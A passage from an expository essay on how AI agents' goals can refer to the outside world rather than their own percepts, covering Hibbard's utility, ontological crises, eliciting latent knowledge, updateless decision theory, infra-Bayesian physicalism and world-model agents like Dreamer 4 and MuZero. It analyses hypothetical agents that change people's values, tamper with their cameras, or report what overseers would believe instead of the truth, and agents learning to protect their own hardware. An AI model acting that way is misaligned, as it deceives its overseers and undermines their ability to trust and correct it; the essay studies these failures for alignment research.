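
Even an agent that interprets all its evidence correctly can change the facts that determine its goal. Suppose the drone could reach you more easily at home, so it phones you and gets you to go there. It hasn't faked any evidence, because you really are at home when it arrives. This is harmless when the goal is to deliver a sandwich, but an agent that learns its goal from people's values could find it easier to change those values than to satisfy them. Hibbard suggests judging future outcomes by the values people have now, so that an agent gains nothing by altering them. But he also thinks the agent must keep updating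 its picture of people's values, because nobody would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries.

### Goals about what happens after the agent's end

AIXI's sum of rewards includes nothing after its last cycle. Wyeth and Hutter's general version can have a wider goal because its utility function can assign scores to histories that stop as well as to infinite ones. If the missing probability in the agent's forecasts is its chance of death, the value of a policy is the average score over both kinds of history.

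With ordinary rewards, a history that ends is worth the rewards collected up to that point, but Wyeth and Hutter's definition doesn't require this. A designer could combine their definition with Hibbard's idea and let the utility of a history that ends also depend on the expected state of the world afterwards.

Suppose an agent has collected a reward of 10 and is about to take its last action. It can give up one unit of that reward to leave a warning for the next traveller, which would raise her chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9. AIXI leaves no warning, because 10 is more than 9. If the designer values the traveller's survival at 5, leaving the warning has an expected value of 9 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5, and not leaving it has an expected value of 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. An agent that maximizes this value leaves the warning, although it will never learn whether she survived.

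This works only if the agent's model continues after its percepts stop. A program like Hutter's, which computes a whole universe and reads off the percepts separately, can do this, but one that is merely stuck in a calculation has no later states to evaluate. The goal also makes sense only if the missing probability represents the chance that the agent ceases to exist, rather than ignorance about its next percept.

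An agent may also have no best policy if its utility depends heavily on the far future. Wyeth and Hutter guarantee a best policy only if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. They describe an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of $1-1/t$ if it presses in cycle $t$. Pressing in cycle 10 yields 0.9 and pressing in cycle 100 yields 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more cycle. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best.

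Hibbard's agent avoids this because it gives each time step a utility between 0 and 1 and weights later steps so that the weights have a finite sum. A designer can do the same for the time after the agent's end. For example, an agent that wants a library to outlast it could value each century the library stands half as much as the century before.

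## How a goal picks out things in a learned model

An agent that uses Hibbard's utility formula can help its friend only if it can find her in its model, but the programs in a universal mixture have no parts labeled "friend" or "suffering". One program with a lot of weight may contain some bits that change whenever she falls ill, while another may spread the same information over billions of simulated atoms. A rule that locates her in one program may therefore fail in the other.

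Goals about percepts avoid this difficulty. The designers know which wire carries the reward, and that wire stays the same however much the agent's model changes. If nobody can say how a goal picks out a hidden state, AIXI's kind of goal may be the only kind designers can write down.

### Matching descriptions to a model

How designers can define a goal depends on how much they already know about the environment. If they know all of it, as in chess, Hibbard has them program the model themselves and attach the goal to it directly. If they know nothing about it, they can't define a goal on hidden states. Hibbard doubts that a reward signal would solve this problem, because designers would need to know a lot about the environment to know that the signal accurately indicates what the agent should do.

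The physical world lies in between, because nobody can program a complete model of it, but designers know that it contains people, buildings and crops. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, which may include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. For a person, it might give a name and address, a physical description and some recordings. Once the agent has learned a model, an algorithm searches the model for a structure that matches the specification.

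In his toy world of three bits, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable in the learned model fits. He assumes that algorithms can also match harder specifications, such as one about a particular person's health, but doesn't describe how they would work.

If nothing in the model fits, the agent may fail, or it may keep learning in case something fits later. Hibbard also notes that several things may fit, but gives no rule for choosing among them. A photograph of the friend fits her, her twin sister and a good waxwork. It also fits the part of the model that computes what the camera shows when she stands in front of it. That part may even fit best, because the photograph also came from a camera. If so, an agent that chose the closest match would have a goal about pictures, and would play the recording instead of helping her.

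One remedy is to let the agent stay unsure about what the specification means. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the goal being about the friend herself and 0.3 to it being about her picture on the screen. With the earlier figures, helping is worth 0.8 in both cases. Playing the recording is worth 0.3 if the goal is about her and 1 if it is about the picture, which averages 0.51, so the agent helps. It would prefer the recording only if the probability that the goal is about her fell below 2/7. But if the agent can do both, it will, because doing both is worth 0.86.

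### Carrying a goal over to a new model

Even a correct match may not last, because the agent may replace its model with one that has a different ontology (the set of things and states a model contains). De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal would no longer have a definite meaning.

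His solution is to translate the new model into the old one. A map $\phi$ gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $t$ of the old one. The utility of the new state is then

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_t \phi(t\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(t).$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc adds a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other. One can test a pair of maps by translating a state of the new model into the old model, using the old model to predict the result of an action, and translating that result back. The translated result should be as close as possible to the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

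He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the last one. Then it learns that the corridor has five. The table below shows the results, rounded, for the best map his program found. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

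| New square | Corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old square 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old square 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old square 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Old square 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old square 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to the new fourth square. This is right if the designer wanted the agent next to the right-hand end, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. Both descriptions fit the old third square, and the old utility function doesn't record which one the designer meant.

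De Blanc's search found several different maps that no small change could improve, and he reports the best of ten runs. With a different measure of closeness, a different map might score best. If two hidden states behave identically, swapping them doesn't change the score, so a goal about one can end up attached to the other. He calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones.

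He also suggests that designers could define the goal on one model that they understand and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. For a universal mixture, this would mean finding the friend in every program. But the translation has to map every state of a new model to something in the old one, even when the old model describes something that doesn't exist.

### Wanting ghosts to be happy

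John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes up that possibility in *The Pointers Problem*. He argues that people's values take as input the things in their own models of the world, and that some of those things correspond to nothing outside the model. For example, someone might want ghosts to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they were. Wentworth asks what an AI trying to help that person should do if there are no ghosts.

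Other variables do correspond to something. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and even an alien with very different ideas could discover that examining one tree gives it information about other trees. The pointers problem is to say when a variable in someone's model corresponds to something in the world or in another model, and what it corresponds to.

An AI can't avoid the problem by asking people to judge the results. In Wentworth's example, it asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds in which the news shows mass graves, but they don't notice killings that no picture shows. The AI concludes that people want mass killings kept out of the news. Asking people to rank its plans instead would work only if they could foresee the consequences. Someone from the Middle Ages, for example, couldn't judge a plan that relied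 on genetic engineering, because nothing in his model of the world corresponds to it.

The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may leave out things the person values. This is a real dilemma when those things are ghosts, though no design could satisfy a goal about ghosts, and a human who devoted her life to them would fail too. Trees and friends are different because a good model of the world has to account for them somehow.

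Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a translation between two models must exist. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as the left and right halves of a tank of gas, but their models may contain different hidden variables. Each hidden variable must explain everything the two halves have in common. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if her variable can be worked out from either half alone.

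This is because Bob could use the complete state of the left half, which trivially accounts for whatever the halves share, as his hidden variable. For his variable to determine Alice's, hers must be computable from the left half alone. He could have used the right half instead, so hers must be computable from that alone too. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium passes this test, unlike the speed of a single molecule, because it can be worked out from any sizeable portion of the gas.

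The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value, tossed 1,000 times and then 1,000 times more. On average, the second batch leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, compared with 1 bit for the result of a fair toss. Any hidden variable that explains what the two batches have in common, such as the bias, therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

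This supports the hope that an AI's model will contain many human concepts in some form. But if the friend's pain shows in her voice and not in her face, we can't infer it from her face alone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that her pain has a counterpart in another model, although it may have one. Wentworth and Lorell also leave open how to find out which words refer to which variables. A forum post from June 2026, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, criticizes this line of work for having too few concrete examples and tying them too loosely to the mathematics.

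### A reporter that repeats what people would believe

Designers could train a program to answer questions about the agent's model, and define the goal by the program's answers instead of writing a specification. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies this idea using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake.

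The AI's predictor must have represented the switch somehow to predict the video. So the designers add a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training can't tell apart. The "direct translator" finds the states that stand for the diamond and reports where it is. The "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the AI's actions. Both answer every training question correctly, but only the direct translator reports a theft that no person could detect. The human simulator even does better in training if people make mistakes in the data. If they get 2% of the answers wrong, always because of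 the same trick, the human simulator reproduces every answer, while the direct translator doesn't match that 2%.

The human simulator uses only the video and the actions from the model. An agent whose goal is for that reporter to answer "yes" therefore has a goal about its percepts again, which is preference solipsism, even though its designers meant to give it a goal about the diamond.

A penalty on complexity could eventually favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The human simulator needs a model of how people think, which the direct translator doesn't, but that model has a fixed size, whereas the translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows. A penalty on computing time can also favour the human simulator. Suppose a thief first makes sure that nobody will ever notice anything, and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter can save time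 by answering "It's still there" as soon as it is clear what people will believe, without working out what the thief decides.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal states. The human simulator can earn this reward by using those states as random numbers to choose between explanations that fit the video.

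In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this difficulty. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own beliefs. Suppose that whoever marks the answers is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce an agent that simulates the marker instead of an honest one. If the marker makes mistakes that the agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the marker.

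The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an agent could still be honest. It doesn't cover methods that also examine how the agent arrives at its answers, or methods that happen to favour honest agents for some other reason. The theorem also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it sets aside the problem of missing labels. An agent could have a variable that everyone agrees means "the diamond is in the room" and still learn to report something else.

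The agent's workings are currently hard to examine. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tests methods that separate a neural network's activity into features. A feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts. So a feature that is active when the friend is ill may capture only part of what the network represents about her health, and a designer may not be able to safely attach a goal to it.

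Language models may help supply the missing labels. *Traceable Latent Variable Discovery Based on Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that earlier methods showed where hidden variables belong in a causal model but not what they mean, and uses several language models together to propose meanings. But a language model trained on human writing may produce a plausible label that is wrong for the same reason that a human simulator's answer can be.

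### How human thoughts refer to things

Nothing in a person's brain is labeled "friend" either, yet people seem to think about their friends and want things for them. Philosophers disagree about how this is possible.

According to causal theories, a mental state is about whatever normally causes it. This seems to suit an artificial agent, because a friend's health causes changes in the part of its model that tracks her. But the light she reflects and the camera signal also cause those changes, so the theory has to explain why that part of the model is about her and not about the signal. One answer is that it tracks her through the camera, the telephone and her letters, and she is the common cause of what arrives through all three. If the agent knows that the screen is showing a recording, that part of the model stops tracking the screen but continues to track her. A critic could say that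 it is about a long list of images, sounds and letters, but the list would need a new entry for every new way of hearing from her.

Causes alone don't determine what a state is about. Bergman discusses a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog stick out its tongue at passing flies. An airgun pellet may trigger the same state just as reliably, but it seems wrong to conclude that the state is about pellets.

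Teleological theories explain this by the state's function. The frog has the state because it helped the frog's ancestors catch food, so the frog makes a mistake when a pellet triggers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the difference between correct and incorrect representation arguably central. An agent can be wrong about its friend only if that difference applies to its representations too.

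An artificial agent has no ancestors, but it can have a history of learning. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* discusses a puzzle in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. If functions come only from a history of evolution and learning, the copy's states have no functions, so its thoughts are about nothing. By the same standard, an agent whose complete code someone typed by accident would not refer to anything, but one that had learned about its friend from experience could.

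According to PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to such theories is that functions are not definite enough. The frog's state helped its ancestors catch flies, but it also helped them catch small, dark, moving objects, which were mostly flies where they lived. The reporter in the vault has the same ambiguity. Training selected it because its answers were true, and also because they were what people would believe. Training would resolve this ambiguity if it included cases where the true answer differed from what people would believe, for example if the designers rewarded true answers that would have surprised any observer. But the designers can only do this where they have another way of finding out the truth.

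Hilary Putnam's 1981 brain-in-a-vat argument suggests a limit on what an agent can refer to. The brain has always lived in a vat, where a computer provides all its experiences. Putnam argued that because the brain has never had contact with trees, its word "tree" doesn't refer to them. It might refer instead to the images the brain experiences, or to the parts of the computer's program that produce them. An agent trained entirely in a simulation is in a similar position. If its concept "friend" refers to part of the simulation's program, its goal is about something outside itself, though not about a human being. If the concept refers only to a series of images, the agent is a preference solipsist. An agent with a camera and motors in the real world has the contact with people that the brain lacks.

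Frances Egan, a philosopher who commented on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, holds that none of the existing causal or teleological theories gives mental states the precise content we take them to have. If she is right, it is also unclear exactly what human thoughts refer to, but few people would conclude from this that nobody has ever wanted anything for a friend.

The lack of labels would be a barrier in principle only if it stopped artificial agents, but not people, from referring to things. None of these arguments shows that it does. An agent can have causal contact with a person and a history of learning about her, and Hibbard's toy agent finds its hidden bit from a description. Researchers still lack a general method for finding something like "the friend is well" in a complicated learned model and checking that the match is right. This design problem could prove very hard, because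 the agent may find a match that works in every test but fails later.

Matching a goal to the wrong thing in the model doesn't make an agent a preference solipsist unless that thing is the agent's own percepts. An agent that mistakes a waxwork for its friend and keeps the waxwork safe doesn't help her, but it still wants something outside itself.

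## Agents that model the world first and their senses second

Hibbard's agent wants something it never observes, but it still starts from its percepts, because it fits its model to them. Bensinger and others think an agent should instead start by supposing that there is a world and that the agent is one object in it, and then work out what that object would perceive.

### Bridge rules

Bensinger calls the search for such a method naturalized induction. Each hypothesis pairs a physical world with a bridge rule that links events in that world to the agent's percepts. Under one rule, the agent might see red whenever a certain memory cell in a robot's chest holds a high voltage. Another rule might use a different cell, or have the percepts stop if the chip melts. The agent assigns a probability to each pair and revises its beliefs about both the world and the rule as it learns.

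A Solomonoff predictor has one fixed bridge rule, under which the agent perceives a symbol when the program prints it. A program can still simulate a robot with a camera, as Hutter's pair of programs could, but it doesn't identify the robot's chip as the place where the predictor itself reasons. Bensinger concludes that AIXI could learn that a blow to the chip changes its percepts without learning that the blow could also change how it thinks.

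However, bridge rules concern beliefs. An agent with a perfect bridge rule would know exactly where its reward circuit is, and it could still want only a high voltage in that circuit.

### What a bridge costs

Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that bridge rules create a new problem for agents that prefer simple hypotheses. The laws of physics don't refer to cameras, so a rule that turns quantum fields into pixels has to be long, probably longer than the laws themselves. Every hypothesis needs such a rule, which makes all of the agent's hypotheses complex.

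In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains why this matters with the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, but a program that prints pixels already contains a description of the camera, so the extra clause about pixels can be short. If it adds 20 bits, the hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If the clause had to specify this one camera in terms of particles, it might add a million bits, and the hypothesis would have negligible weight.

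One towel is enough to refute the hypothesis, so the example is not very worrying by itself. The problem is more serious when the agent can't safely run the test. In Kosoy's more alarming case, beings in another universe simulate the AI's percepts and write them somewhere easy to describe. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, the AI will consider the simulation $2^{100}$ times as likely as an equally simple ordinary world. The beings could then feed it a false forecast that leads it to do something irreversible. An agent that cared about people could harm them this way, because it would be trying to help people in the wrong world. Kosoy grants that the story sounds absurd, and it does require beings with a motive to do this.

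### Preferences over whole universes

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thinks an agent may not need bridge rules. He starts from the fact that mathematics has physical consequences. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one. An algorithm's output for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever a physical system runs that algorithm.

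The agent therefore asks what would follow, in all the universes it cares about, if its algorithm gave a certain output. Its preferences are about these universes, and it needs no reward channel. If $f$ is a rule that assigns an action to every possible input, the agent picks the $f$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_q w(q)\,V(q\mid f).$$

Here $w(q)$ is the weight of universe $q$ before any input arrives, and $V(q\mid f)$ is the value of everything that happens in $q$ if the agent's algorithm computes $f$.

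Suppose an agent outside a mine can hear tapping or silence. In one universe, with weight 0.3, a trapped miner is tapping. In another, also with weight 0.3, a loose pipe makes the same sound. In the third, with weight 0.4, the mine is empty and silent. Rescuing the miner has a value of 5, and digging has a value of -1.

| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Never dig | 0 |
| Dig if there is tapping | 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 |
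| Always dig | 0.9 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.5 |

The agent digs when it hears tapping, even if it will never find out whether anyone was there. (An agent that revised its probabilities after hearing the tapping would also dig. The theory is called updateless because it chooses the whole rule in advance and leaves the weights alone.)

A commenter on Bensinger's 2014 post applied the same reasoning to the anvil. The agent searches each universe for things that depend on its output. After an anvil crushes its computer, much less depends on that output, so the agent loses most of its power to get what it wants. It therefore avoids the anvil without a special concept of death.

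### How much this solves

Dai suggested in the same discussion that the problem Bensinger was writing about at length might already be solved. An agent has to recognise which physical systems carry out its algorithm. But Dai saw this as no different from recognising which computers are searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, and any generally intelligent system needs some way to do that.

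Yudkowsky replied that updateless decision theory covers at most one aspect of the problem. In his own version of the equation, the agent chooses among maps from sensory inputs to actions, so the form of the inputs must already be fixed. The theory doesn't include a way to revise the map if someone adds a new sensor. He listed other gaps, including which universes to consider and with what weights, how the agent finds its own algorithm inside them, and how it reasons about large objects without simulating every atom.

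Dai agreed that the weights were an open problem. He hoped a good theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about mathematical facts not yet worked out, would provide several of the other answers. He said a preprocessor could convert any sensor's signal into a standard digital format. He considered a problem solved if it could be reduced to another that researchers must solve anyway. Yudkowsky disagreed, and expected a theory of logical uncertainty to leave most of the work undone, much as one can't work out what to believe about the weather from the rules of probability alone.

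Yudkowsky seems right that nobody could build an agent from Dai's outline. But the outline is enough to answer the narrower question of motives, because the agent's preferences are over universes rather than histories. Someone still has to write $V$, which is as hard as finding a friend in a learned model.

### Which computations the universe runs

Kosoy and Appel formalize this general approach in infra-Bayesian physicalism, where a hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. The hypothesis includes beliefs about programs because no agent can compute every program's output.

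Roughly speaking, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, when someone works out 7 × 9 on a calculator, the number on the screen depends on the answer, but nothing physical would depend on it if nobody ever did the sum or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. Kosoy and Appel's "bridge transform" is a formula that derives which programs are running from the joint belief.

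The agent knows its own code, so it can find itself in a hypothesized world by the same method, without a separate rule about cameras. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its code receiving a red room as input and deciding which hand to lift. If the hypothesized world would differ depending on that decision, then that world contains the agent looking at a red room.

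This requires the infra-Bayesian part of the theory, in which an agent holds a set of probability distributions and judges each policy by the worst of them. An ordinary Bayesian who is certain that 7 × 9 is 63 can't sensibly ask how the world would look if it were 42. For such an agent, according to Kosoy and Appel, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

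The agent tries to minimise a loss, which is a utility with the sign reversed. The loss depends only on which programs are running and what they output. A selfish agent's loss concerns its own code, and might be low when that code receives the percepts of a warm bath. A loss can also concern programs that represent other people or a whole society. The percepts no longer define the goal unless the designer chooses that they should.

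One advantage is that the goal survives a change in physics. De Blanc's agent had to translate its goal when quantum fields replaced atoms in its physics, but a program stays the same whatever hardware it runs on. A drawback is that a simulated person counts exactly as much as a biological one. Kosoy also told Filan that the number of copies makes no difference, because there is no clear point at which a computer that does everything twice becomes two computers. This implies that the loss would not change if a second person were in exactly the same pain as the first.

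### Why the agent could not wish suffering away

The original theory also restricts what an agent can want. Its monotonicity principle says that running more programs can never increase the loss. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, a red room and a green room. Then the loss must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither})\ \ge\ L(\text{red}),\,L(\text{green})\ \ge\ L(\text{both}).$$

The agent may prefer red to green, but it can't prefer having no experience to either one. More generally, under the agent's preferences, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery never makes things worse.

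The restriction arises because, under the bridge transform, the agent can never be sure that a program is not running. However detailed the agent's model of physics, something smaller could be running more programs. Suppose the agent can cure a patient, and its loss is 10 if the program for her suffering runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent does nothing, the loss is 10. If it cures her, the worst-case loss is still 10, because the program might be running somewhere below the level of known physics, so the agent has no reason to cure her.

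Still, a monotone agent can care about people to some extent. For example, its loss could be 10 if neither a suffering nor a healthy version of the patient runs, 5 if only the suffering version runs, and 0 if the healthy version runs, with or without the other. This satisfies the principle. The agent now cures her, because that guarantees a loss of 0 instead of 5. But it would rather she suffered than didn't exist, and once the healthy version is running somewhere, it will do nothing to stop the suffering one.

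Most people who want suffering not to occur want more than this. Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a new bridge transform, which it credits to Kosoy. The old transform always left open the possibility that every program was running. The new one keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, along with whatever those possibilities imply. The agent can then believe that curing the patient ends her suffering, so the cure reduces its loss from 10 to 0. Because the loss covers programs wherever they run, the agent also has a reason not to simulate a suffering person in detail while making its own forecasts.

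The new transform behaves oddly when a hypothesis contains no information about how a program relates to the physical world. It gives high confidence that the two are unconnected, and so that the program isn't running. If the program represents someone's pain, an agent that doesn't know whether anyone is in pain would become confident that nobody is. An agent that weighs many hypotheses might seldom rely on one with so little information, but overlooking someone's pain is a bad way to err.

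*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory: nobody has yet proved how well such an agent would do as it learns. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the framework to physics, calls it "still somewhat tentative".

### In defence of the boundary

All this may be unnecessary if an agent with fixed inputs and outputs can learn that it has a body. One of Bensinger's readers, who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter, reported that Hutter didn't expect it to matter in practice. An agent can watch itself through its own camera, much as a person writing sees the pen, the hand and the words. It would learn to model its hardware this way, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

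Another reader imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places that share their data. When one machine is destroyed, AIXI stops receiving percepts from that place and can no longer act there. It could learn from this that losing machines is bad, and might well protect the rest. An AIXI specialist similarly argued that if someone rewires the robot so that the command for the left arm moves the right one, AIXI faces a different computable environment and can learn the new arrangement.

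These replies deal with damage to sensors and limbs. They are less helpful for damage to the reasoning itself, which AIXI's formula leaves out. The boundary may still be a good simplification. A commenter pointed out that signals from outside affect an agent very differently from changes to its memory, and that people managed for a long time without understanding their brains. Kosoy herself thinks that researchers can begin to study self-improvement without physicalism. She also allows that some agents with a boundary might discover physicalism themselves if they have a computer that can run a short version of their code.

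Bensinger worries that an agent with a boundary, even one that wanted real paperclips, might tamper with its camera because it believes this creates them. The proof about expected evidence addresses part of this worry. An agent whose model correctly describes the tampering gains nothing from fake pictures, whichever side of a boundary it puts itself on. An agent with a wrong model could still make the mistake Bensinger describes.

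### Which tests these designs pass

Modelling the world first isn't enough for an agent to pass any of the four tests, because naturalized induction gives it beliefs without determining its goal. A physicalist agent with a selfish loss would still be a preference solipsist, even if it understood its place in the universe very well. It would accept the stream of perfect fake percepts, leave the miner where he is, leave no warning for whoever comes next, and drop its teacher as soon as she stopped affecting its inputs.

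An updateless agent with preferences about other people's lives passes all four tests if its model contains those people. Since it has no reward to give up, the tests have to require it to give up something else it values, such as the effort of digging. It refuses the fake stream because the stream saves nobody. It leaves the warning because its preferences cover what happens after it is gone, and it stays loyal to the teacher if it values her welfare for its own sake.

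A physicalist agent with a loss about other people gives similar answers, but its answer about the fake stream depends on what the device computes. If the device only plays pictures of the teacher looking happy, it doesn't run the program for her mind, so the agent refuses it. If the device simulates her completely, the agent counts the simulation as her. Under the old theory, an agent with a loss like the one for the patient could leave the original teacher to suffer, because a happy version of her is already running. The 2025 version allows a loss that also counts the suffering, and an agent with that loss would still help the original teacher.

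## Reinforcement learning from learned world models

Nobody has built an updateless or a physicalist agent, but researchers have built agents that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions. Many of these agents learn from rewards, as AIXI does. AIXI weighs every program that fits its history, while a typical agent of this kind has one neural network and a separate part that predicts reward from the network's hidden states. This makes it easier to ask where in the machine the goal is.

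*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. People use it for video generators, simulators, and sometimes policies, which are the rules by which agents pick actions. Here it means a learned model that predicts how hidden states, percepts and rewards change with the agent's actions.

### Practising in an imagined game

Dreamer 4 is an agent for the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It never touched the game during training, which had four steps:

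1. One network learns to compress each image into a much smaller set of numbers and to rebuild the image from them, even with up to 90% of the image missing.
2. Another network takes the compressed images and the player's actions so far, and learns to predict the next compressed image. It starts from random noise and cleans it up in four passes.
3. A small network called the reward head learns to predict, from the hidden states, when a player will complete one of twenty tasks. Another, the policy head, learns to imitate the players.
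4. Starting from a recorded scene, the policy head picks actions, the model generates what follows, and the reward head predicts the rewards. A value head estimates the total reward still to come. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and the rest less likely.

The agent therefore improves on the human players by pursuing predicted rewards in predicted scenes. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 0.3%, so at twenty steps per second, a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value. Experienced players need 20 minutes to find a diamond, and a reward that far away counts for practically nothing. During play, the agent receives a sequence of intermediate tasks that leads up to diamonds.

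Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a general vision-language model and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested.

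Dreamer 4 separates its forecasts from its goals, much as AIXI does. It uses one world model for all twenty tasks, and the part that makes forecasts has no access to the task, so its forecasts depend on the agent's actions but not on the agent's goal. Hafner and colleagues also trained this part on an ordinary sample of the recordings, rather than one rich in successes, to keep the model from being too optimistic.

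### A person who never affects reward

MuZero, an earlier agent from the company DeepMind, has a model that can leave out far more. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the next reward, the total reward to come, and the move that a longer search would choose. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the error it learns to reduce is

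$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\ell^{\,r}_k+\ell^{\,v}_k+\ell^{\,p}_k\right),$$

where the three terms are the errors in reward, value and policy $k$ steps ahead, and $K$ is 5. Nothing in this sum requires the hidden state to match the real state of the world, or even to contain enough information to rebuild the picture on the screen. With this model, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

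Suppose an agent's camera shows a neighbour's window, her lamp is on half the time, and nothing about her ever affects reward. If a Dreamer-type model's compressed image omits whether the lamp is on, its best reconstruction shows the window at half brightness, with an average squared error of 0.25 in that region (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). Training therefore pushes the model to encode whether the lamp is on. MuZero's error is the same whether or not its model encodes this, so the model may do so by accident, but training does not push it to.

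A model can record the lamp without representing the neighbour. A Dreamer-type model might learn that she goes to bed at eleven, since this helps it predict the image, but representing a pain that never shows would not improve its predictions. It may also stop representing her when the camera turns away, because Dreamer 4's scenes stay consistent for only 9.6 seconds. Dreamer 4 and MuZero do not search for the shortest laws that fit their data, as a universal predictor does, so both could omit a trapped miner who is never seen and never affects reward.

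Modeling more of the world doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that a version of MuZero that also learned to predict its observations had a slightly more accurate model but behaved much the same. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) tested an earlier version of Dreamer by stopping either the rewards or the images from shaping its hidden states. The agent relied mostly on the images, although it still chose its actions by predicted reward.

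### What a general agent has to know

MuZero's gaps may be a luxury of agents with narrow tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its design. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change.
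- The agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other.
- A goal requires certain states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, where $n$ is greater than 1, and "or" can join several sequences.
- The agent chooses without randomness. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

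Let $P$ be the true probability that some action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.011 for sequences of 5,001.

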